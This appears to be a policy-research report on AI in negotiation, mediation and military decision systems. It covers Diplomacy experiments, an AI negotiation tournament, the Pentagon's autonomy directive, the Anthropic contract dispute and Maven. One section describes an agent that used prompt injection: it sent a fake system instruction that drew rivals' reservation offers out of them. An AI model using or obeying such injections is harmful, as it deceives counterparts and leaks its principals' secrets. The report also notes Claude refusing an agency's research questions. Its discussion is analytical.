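In Fearon's model, it should matter little whether a machine wrote a private assurance, but these players treated the machine differently. Unlike the 2022 players, they knew some of their opponents were machines, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. That may have made them suspicious of honest messages. Cicero's messages may also have been less convincing in themselves. It sent far more than people did, and it did not account for how a conversation might affect a relationship beyond the current turn. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody labeled Cicero's messages as human or a person's messages as machine-written.

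Cicero's language model was tiny by current standards, so its poor persuasion is weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 could do. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes test software that lets any language model play the full game, so repeating the measurements would be fairly easy.

### A tournament of negotiating agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents negotiated only with each other. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for the agents, which then negotiated 180,098 times. Participants could first practise on the sale of a used lamp and see how their agents did in the sale of a table. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of several tasks. The sale of a chair concerned only the price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. A rental contract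 and a job contract covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on whatever they cared about less.

A language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs). An agent could score high on both or low on both.

Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in every type of task. Counting failed negotiations, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value for both sides combined. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. Warmth seems to have helped by preventing breakdowns. Dominant agents won a larger share of the money in the price negotiations, but their conversations ran longer, and long conversations tended to end without agreement.

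MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that an AI agent instructed to use "ruthless tactics" did badly because other agents kept walking away. Another agent, called Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well on nearly every measure.

A government may not gain by instructing its negotiators, or its software, to be warm, as some invented figures show. Suppose a warm agent makes a deal in 80 percent of its negotiations and gets 48 points out of 100 each time, while a hard one makes a deal in 60 percent and gets 55. If failure is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 38.4 points and the hard one 33. Now suppose the bargainers are evenly matched states and failure means a war that each would value at 40, as in the earlier example in which each side lost a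 tenth of the prize by fighting. The warm state then averages 46.4 points and the hard state 49, although the hard state fights twice as many wars and each war destroys 20 points.

So the advantage of warmth depends on what happens when talks fail. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, since a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves.

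The link between warmth and success is also a correlation. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written instructions that were also better in other ways. The researchers could have tested this by randomly adding a warm or a cold paragraph to the same instructions.

### An agent that tricked its rivals

One of the best agents at claiming value for itself used prompt injection, in which outside text makes a model follow instructions that its owner did not give. This tactic has no real equivalent among people. The agent sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their final one, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. Some complied, which revealed the worst terms they would accept, and the agent then refused anything better for them. Other agents rated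 the experience of dealing with it very poorly, and the competition counted those ratings, which lowered its overall score.

The overall winner was more conventional. Its instructions were to reason in writing before making an offer and to keep that reasoning hidden. It had to rank the issues, set a walk-away point and work out what the other side probably wanted. Negotiation textbooks recommend the same preparation, but a person could hardly repeat it before each of nearly 400 negotiations.

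The trick matters more to a government than the score, because the least a state would settle for in a crisis is among its most valuable secrets, and a rival who learned it could take nearly all the benefit of a deal. A human ambassador would not reveal the minister's instructions just because a note claimed to come from the ministry's computer system. The agents dated from early 2025, and developers have since had good reason to make models resist such messages. But a rival's intelligence service would also try much harder than a contestant in a university competition.

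*LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models in bargaining, including six situations in which one side had more power. People adapted to their position and to what they could infer about the other side. The models tended to stay near one end of the range of possible agreements, however much leverage they had. In the bargaining model of war, leverage comes largely from the chance of winning a war, so an agent that ignored it could demand more than a stronger rival would concede. The study found no improvement from better models, but models have changed a great deal since then, so this finding needs retesting more than most.

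### Drafting statements for people who disagree

Google DeepMind tested AI in the role of mediator. Its system, the Habermas Machine, has its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it on British adults who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in all. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

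1. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose which to show.
3. The members ranked the statements they saw, and the system returned the winner to the group.
4. Each member privately wrote a criticism of the winner.
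5. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members ranked those too.
6. The members chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to write statements as the mediator. These mediators were amateurs with some training, and they could earn a generous bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56 percent of the time. The machine's drafts were somewhat longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the analysis controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what the group thought.

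Agreement within groups also rose by about eight points, measured as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average change equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change when people only read and rated each other's opinions, without any group statement.

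Much of the convergence may come from having a well-drafted common statement, whoever writes it. In an exploratory analysis, views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The machine's main advantage may therefore be speed, since it produced its drafts in seconds while people needed several minutes.

The minority averaged 29 percent of a group, but its opinions made up about 36 percent of the revised statements by the researchers' measure. That would matter in talks between a government and a smaller armed group, which may fear that any joint text will mostly reflect the government's position. However, when the researchers ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinion did not shift on Brexit, though it did on some other questions, including a little on the minimum wage. Sovereignty over an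 island probably resembles Brexit more than the minimum wage.

### A mediator in an angry dispute

The people in those groups disagreed but had no dispute with each other. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses a simulated dispute in which a buyer believes an online shop has sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. 164 people played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had no mediator, some had GPT-5, and some had a person recruited online. The parties could negotiate over the refund, the two reviews and apologies. If either walked away, nobody earned a bonus.

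A good settlement in this dispute depends on trading concessions. The buyer put 57 of 100 points on a full refund and 14 on keeping the bad review up. Sellers on average put 39 points on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the review removed. If the buyer gets the refund and the seller gets the review removed, the pair gains 87 points from these two issues. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, they gain 53.

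| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended in a walk-away | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Chances to intervene that the mediator used to suggest a trade | 38% | n/a | 7% |

The differences in walk-aways are not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the mediator. If the true gap between the AI and human mediators were the 11 points seen here, researchers would need about 340 disputes with each to have a good chance of detecting it.

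Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI intervened, but did not fall significantly after a human mediator intervened. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human judgments fairly well for anger but hardly at all for fear. In disputes with more room for trades, the AI also seemed to help the parties find more joint value, but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

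The sellers learned only afterwards that the buyer, and in some cases the mediator, was an AI. Wongkamjan and colleagues' players, who knew that machines were taking part, trusted the machine's messages less. If governments knew their mediator was a machine, it might calm them less than this one calmed the sellers. Hale and Gratch also say that, because their human mediators were novices, the AI would need to be compared with trained mediators before it could be used in high-stakes professional settings.

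### Help for the person at the table

Governments that promise augmentation would keep a person in the talks and use AI to help. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) compared three forms of AI help in live bargaining games between three people. Each player played one game with an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate, in random order. The coach commented on offers the player had drafted but not yet sent, and the delegate bargained on the player's behalf. The adviser and the coach fit the official idea that a person decides, but the delegate fits it only if the player sets firm limits beforehand.

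AI coaching can be less useful than a good handbook. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 267 people prepared for a difficult conversation at work with a specially designed AI coach, an ordinary chatbot or a written handbook based on the same theory as the coach. The conversations were about a raise, a promotion or time off, according to an earlier account of the project, *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025). The coach reduced fear more than the chatbot did, but people who read the handbook felt more capable than those who used either AI and found it easier to use. In interviews, participants said they wanted an overview before detailed advice, but the coach gave advice one turn at a time. These results measure how people felt, and a negotiator who feels less prepared may still get a better deal.

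*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a similar test of preparation, in which 38 students spent eight to ten minutes with an AI or a human mediator before a simulated conflict between roommates. This test also focused on what participants reported, such as their trust in the mediator and their readiness to see the other side's point of view.

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) uses a scenario much closer to security work. Participants represented an invented aid organisation that needed to get food into a refugee camp commanded by a local militia member, whose guards controlled access. The researchers adapted the case from a field manual for humanitarian negotiators. Participants worked through 15 files, including minutes of earlier meetings, logistics messages, a donor's rules and letters from representatives of the refugees and of the people living nearby. They then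 answered ten questions in their own words about the case and their preparation for the talks.

The commander has armed men and no court can hold him to an agreement, which makes the case closer to a crisis than a salary negotiation is. The questions test whether a person has understood the files and made a sensible plan. That is a large part of a diplomat's work and reasonable to measure, but a good plan may still fail to persuade the commander.

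### What a crisis adds

The main tasks differ from a crisis in what the parties know, what makes a deal hold and what follows if there is none.

| Task | What each party stands to gain | What makes a deal hold | If there is no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Supply centres that everyone can count | Nothing | The players go on fighting |
| Negotiation competition | Points set by the organisers | The organisers score it at once | No sale or contract |
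| Habermas Machine | Nothing directly | There is nothing to carry out | People keep their opinions |
| Refund dispute | A bonus based on stated priorities | The organisers pay the bonus | No bonus |
| Blockade | Each side guesses at the other's resolve | Only the parties' own interests | Possibly war |

Of the games used in these experiments, Diplomacy most resembles crisis negotiation, because players can break their promises and can always use force. But players can lose only position by fighting. The total number of supply centres stays the same however much they fight, so the seven players as a group gain nothing by making peace.

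The obstacles to a deal that bargaining theory identifies, such as private information and promises that nobody can enforce, are mostly missing from the other tasks. Private information can keep a mediator from finding a deal. Suppose state A would accept any share of the prize from 0.4 upwards, and state B would concede any share up to 0.6. A mediator asks each for its limit in confidence and proposes the midpoint, which is 0.5 if both tell the truth. If A claims to need 0.5, the proposal rises to 0.55. B has the same incentive to claim that it can concede no more than 0.5. If both exaggerate slightly more than this, their stated limits no longer overlap, and the mediator concludes that no deal is possible even though one is.

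The AI mediator in the refund dispute did not have this problem because the researchers gave it both sides' priorities and had paid the sellers to state theirs honestly. People who wrote opinions for the Habermas Machine had little reason to misstate them. These experiments have not shown that an AI mediator can get the truth from a party that profits by lying. A mediator that did learn both governments' limits would also be an attractive target for the kind of trick that worked in the competition.

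Delay also matters more in a blockade than in a sale. A seller's position is the same after an hour of argument, but in a blockade the island uses up fuel and either navy can send more ships while the diplomats talk. One side may be negotiating only to gain time. That side could easily exploit an adviser that counts polite messages and small concessions as progress, and a test in which nothing happens outside the conversation cannot reveal this weakness.

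Researchers could add most of these features without soldiers or classified information. They could give each player a privately known strength, let either player attack during the talks or break the agreement afterwards, and compare an AI mediator with a trained human mediator and with no mediator. Recruiting the players would be harder, because running hundreds of disputes for each kind of mediator would take more serving diplomats than most foreign ministries could spare. Estimates of how often talks succeed will therefore probably have to come from members of the public. A smaller group of diplomats could still show what professionals are willing to tell an AI, and whether they would communicate with the other side's AI at all.

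## What governments have promised to leave to people

Governments have made promises about military AI without waiting for the results of experiments. Some are orders to their own armed forces, some are declarations that many states have endorsed, and one is a sentence an official repeated after a summit. A promise is worth more if others could tell when a government had broken it, which depends on the wording and on who is allowed to check.

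### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The most detailed promise is US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its main rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the words "in the loop". Because the rule concerns design, a weapon can comply if its commander is able to use judgment, even if the commander does not do so. A separate rule requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to take "appropriate care", which is no easier to measure.

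Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recalls that in 2016 the American mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the weapon's surroundings. That is reasonable, since an officer defending a ship from missiles has seconds to decide, while one choosing a building to bomb may have a day. But the vagueness leaves an inspector with no fixed standard to apply to either officer.

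The definitions are firmer. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can still override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. These definitions can still be hard to apply in the field. Tan imagines a swarm of drones sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

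Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised defences that protect a base or ship from sudden attack, provided those defences target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. Putting a non-exempt autonomous weapon into service without the approvals or a waiver would therefore be a clear breach.

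The public would probably not find out if the Pentagon approved an autonomous weapon. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through its review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that they still disclose little. Congress is better placed to know, because the law requires the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

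In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of ten officials about ten of these projects, out of more than 300 that use AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the projects after deployment. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a 2021 memo, not from the directive. Still, outsiders are unlikely to notice a fault in a system if the people building it do not know whether anyone will monitor it.

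The directive also has a narrow scope. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or any system that is not a weapon, and it does not bind the CIA, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes in *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*. The directive does not cover the chatbot that misjudged the Chinese ship's cargo, and it would not cover an AI adviser to the president.

### The 2026 revision

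On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised version appears to have become public by early December.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum promises systems that are controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do if a rapid revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). The letter does not contradict the fact sheet, because a commander can be fully accountable for a weapon even if nobody had time to stop it.

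The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. It also states that relying on AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply any.

CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of software and people that finds, chooses and strikes a target, as a weapon system. This would bring much of the software that recommends targets under the directive. It would also make the review harder to apply, because the review suits weapons that change every few years. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms already requires a new review, so software updated every week would need either constant approvals or a definition of "substantial" that excludes most updates.

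### Bills in Congress

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive but needs Congress to change a law. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a member of the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, the bills are meant to preserve human accountability and judgment and protect human skills as AI spreads through the armed forces. Neither has passed. Protecting skills matters because officers who lose them may not know when to overrule a machine, even if they have full authority to do so.

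A Senate committee also approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of the annual defence bill. The House committee's version would instruct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but in less detail and with more deference to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the path to final passage uncertain, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress was still working on the bill in early December. A statute would give the committees more power to demand documents, but if it only repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", it will be about as hard to violate as the directive.

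### Anthropic's contract limits

Anthropic, a supplier to the military, tried to set a firmer limit. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the company let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

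In January 2026, Hegseth told the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He made the demand to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, and Anthropic refused two days later. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the February and March dates from a court opinion.

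Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The Department of War argued that it could not depend on Claude. Its evidence, as summarized by the law firm Steptoe in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission.

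The Pentagon said in June that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that was also true in February, the weapons limit did not prohibit anything the department was doing, and the dispute was about later uses and who would decide on them. A good argument for the government's side is that voters can remove a president but not a supplier. In Anthropic's favour, "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and American law does not require a person to approve each attack.

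Courts have split on the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the statute does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought it did.

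Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse expected the court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors using Claude in government work face legal risk (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

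Unlike the directive, the contract gave somebody outside the government a reason to look for breaches. Anthropic raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Defence officials then questioned whether they could rely on Claude. Other suppliers may be less willing to raise such concerns. According to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, Trump also told agencies in NSPM-11 to cancel contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

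### What states have promised each other

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final version that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, and it is not legally binding. Endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses and that people who use or approve AI should be trained well enough to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. They also agree that they should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not require a person to approve an attack. A state that trained nobody would fall short of the declaration, but there are no inspectors and states have no duty to report.

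About sixty states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Blueprint for Action at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. They accepted that people remain responsible for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. They also called for "appropriate human involvement", a phrase with the same weakness as the Pentagon's. According to The Cove, an Australian Army journal, Britain's armed forces work to "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states have called for "meaningful human control". Someone with oversight might only watch, while control suggests that the person can change what happens.

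In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, in which states affirmed that existing international law applies to military AI throughout its life. They also asked the secretary-general to collect views on military uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, and the Red Cross and Project Ploughshares submissions responded to that request. A year later the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The votes against came from Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi and the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution. Assembly resolutions like these create no new prohibitions, so a state could breach 79/239 only by doing something already illegal.

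Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. The participants agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The 128 parties to the treaty behind the talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

### Nuclear decisions

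Governments have been more specific about nuclear weapons, although their promises differ in an important way.

| Text | What people must control or take part in | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | Britain, France, United States |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The same actions, with a human "in the loop" | United States |
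| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | The same actions | About sixty states |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | United States, China |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states for, 9 against |

Suppose that a warning system with no human staff reports incoming missiles, and a president with six minutes to decide accepts its advice to launch. This would satisfy the promise that Biden and Xi made, because a person made the decision. It would break the 2022 promises, which also cover the steps that inform a decision, such as Petrov's judgment that an alarm was false. The wording also matters, because people can be involved without being in control. The Soviet Perimeter system had a small team to carry out mechanical steps, so its designers could have claimed human involvement, but hardly human control.

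Foreign governments could not easily detect a breach of either promise. American intelligence watched a Perimeter test in 1984 and did not recognise it. The promises may have more effect inside a government, because an officer or a legislator can cite them against a proposal. Congress has also declared that American policy is for AI not to weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

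Other American safeguards are less settled. President Biden's 2024 rules for national security agencies banned uses of AI that would take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind those rules and instructed officials to write new policy. Whether the ban survives probably depends on its contents.

Britain, France and the United States voted against the 2025 resolution, as did Russia, even though its call for human control resembles what the three Western states had promised. This may be because the resolution covers whole communications systems, where much of the automation is old and routine, and presents human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The three had made their 2022 statement at a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The most recent of these conferences ended in May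 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a human role in military AI. He called AI "SI", for super intelligence, as the administration does. Bessent described the agreement in three ways, all reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

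A promise to keep people involved in every military decision would rule out a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode and much else that Directive 3000.09 allows, while a promise to involve a person only in the launch of a major operation would rule out almost nothing that any government is known to want.

China gave yet another account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". This proposal concerns AI in general and does not mention military operations. Frudd reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". No published text contains Bessent's wording. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since the Chinese account does not contradict him. However, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans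 in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The blockade shows why the promise's wording would matter. Suppose an uncrewed Chinese vessel fires on an American escort. China has broken the promise if it covers any military decision, but not if it covers only the launch of a major operation, because people ordered the blockade. Chinese officials could also say that the vessel was under human control because officers had set the conditions for firing. The Americans would have radar tracks and perhaps wreckage, but no record of who approved which decisions. Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents would be easier to check, because ships can observe each other's behavior in an encounter.

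### Advice on whether to go to war

Erskine and Miller argue that almost no rule limits how AI may advise a government on whether to go to war. The UN Charter governs the decision itself, broadly allowing force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, whoever gave the advice.

The binding texts do not cover every military use of AI. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, and Anthropic's contract limits would not have stopped Claude from advising on an invasion. The European Union's AI Act, the strictest general law on AI, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

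The political texts cover a little more than Erskine and Miller acknowledge. The 2023 declaration concerns military AI capabilities in general, so its commitments on training and oversight would cover an AI system that advises the general staff. But they are addressed to military organisations and would probably not cover a system in a president's office or a foreign ministry. Resolution 79/239 directed attention to uses other than weapons, so diplomats have a place to raise the subject. The nuclear promises about "informing" a decision cover advice, but only about nuclear weapons. Bessent's account comes closest to covering the ordinary decision to start a war, but under any of its versions a leader could order an invasion because a model recommended it.

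Neglect and cabinet secrecy only partly explain this gap. A ban on asking a model about war would be nearly impossible to enforce and might deprive a leader of a useful warning, such as a forecast that the quick victory the generals expect is unlikely.

Governments could still require labels on intelligence that AI helped to produce and logs of what officials ask a model during a crisis. These rules would not restrain a leader set on war, but an inspector general or a parliamentary inquiry could check whether they were followed, which is not possible with a requirement for an "appropriate level" of human judgment.

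## Military decision systems in use

Officers overruled computers long before governments promised to keep computers under human control. The best-known incidents both happened in the 1980s. A Soviet officer was right to overrule the computer, but an American ship's crew made a disastrous mistake by doing so.

### A false alarm and an airliner

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Protocol required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report a confirmed attack, but he refused, reasoning that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches, according to a 2026 Arab News article on military AI.

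Petrov used knowledge that the alarm left out, an idea of what the enemy would be trying to achieve. Suppose, with invented figures, that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show so few. An officer who thought an attack and a malfunction equally likely before seeing the number of missiles should then put the chance of an attack at about 2 percent. This reasoning does not require a better sensor.

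Arab News probably goes too far in crediting Petrov with preventing a nuclear strike. Under the procedure Korobushin described, radar would have had to confirm the attack, and it would have found no missiles. A report from Petrov could still have led Soviet leaders to believe for about 15 minutes that they were under attack. Petrov told the BBC 30 years later that nobody would have objected if he had passed the alert on.

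In July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had rejected their computer's correct identification of the plane as an airliner, a mistake that Kahn and colleagues describe.

Always following the machine would have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but it would also have sent Moscow the false alarm that Petrov stopped. Always trusting the person would have had the opposite results. Petrov had evidence from outside the machine and was not under fire, while the crew of the Vincennes were in a battle. With newer systems too, a lot should depend on whether the person approving a strike has evidence that did not pass through the software and enough time to consider it.

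### How Maven turns sensor data into a strike

The main American system is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over. CSIS estimates from Palantir's growth claims that Maven now has about 80,000 users. NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

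The steps below combine accounts from CSIS and from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University.

1. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and displays them on one map. In 2024 Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision programs search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
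3. Analysts check the labels.
4. Staff discard the objects that they may not lawfully attack and rank the others by priority.
5. An algorithm ranks the available weapons and aircraft by considerations such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The software sends the request up the chain of command, and once a commander approves, a user can order the strike from the same screen.
7. Analysts examine new images of the site and record the damage.

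Language models let users question the data in ordinary language, upload documents for analysis and ask for possible courses of action. A former technology chief for Maven said the models could also look for patterns in thousands of detections over time. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it a further five times faster.

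CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no comparison of errors to support this. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It did worse outside deserts, where most of its training images were taken. CSIS reports that performance has improved dramatically since 2024. That is very likely, given how fast AI overall has improved, but the Pentagon has not published newer figures.

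Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could study each target for about 33 times as long, or study about 33 times as many targets for the same time each. Maven makes both possible, and commanders choose between them when they set the number of targets and the deadline.

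### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

The comparison between the corps and the Iraq cell is hardly a measurement. It has no unit of performance, so a reader cannot tell whether the corps matched the cell in speed, number of targets, accuracy or all three. The study was about how the army and its suppliers developed Maven, and Probasco deliberately left out details of how the system works in operations. Between June 2023 and February 2024, her team watched one exercise and interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors,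 many of whom had helped to build Maven.

The two numbers also measure different things. The 2,000 were staff supporting a cell in a real war, against an enemy who hid and moved, while the 20 were the members of a cell in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build the software, and the 20 does not include their engineers. The labour saving may still be large, because nobody had to move detections between systems by hand, but it is probably well short of a hundredfold.

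The claim has grown with repetition. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco as saying that the corps cut targeting time by a factor of 100. The figure seems to come from dividing 2,000 people by 20, which compares staff numbers at equal performance, not speed.

Probasco's interviews include a case in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. So users can catch a machine's faults, at least in an exercise with engineers on hand and no one in danger.

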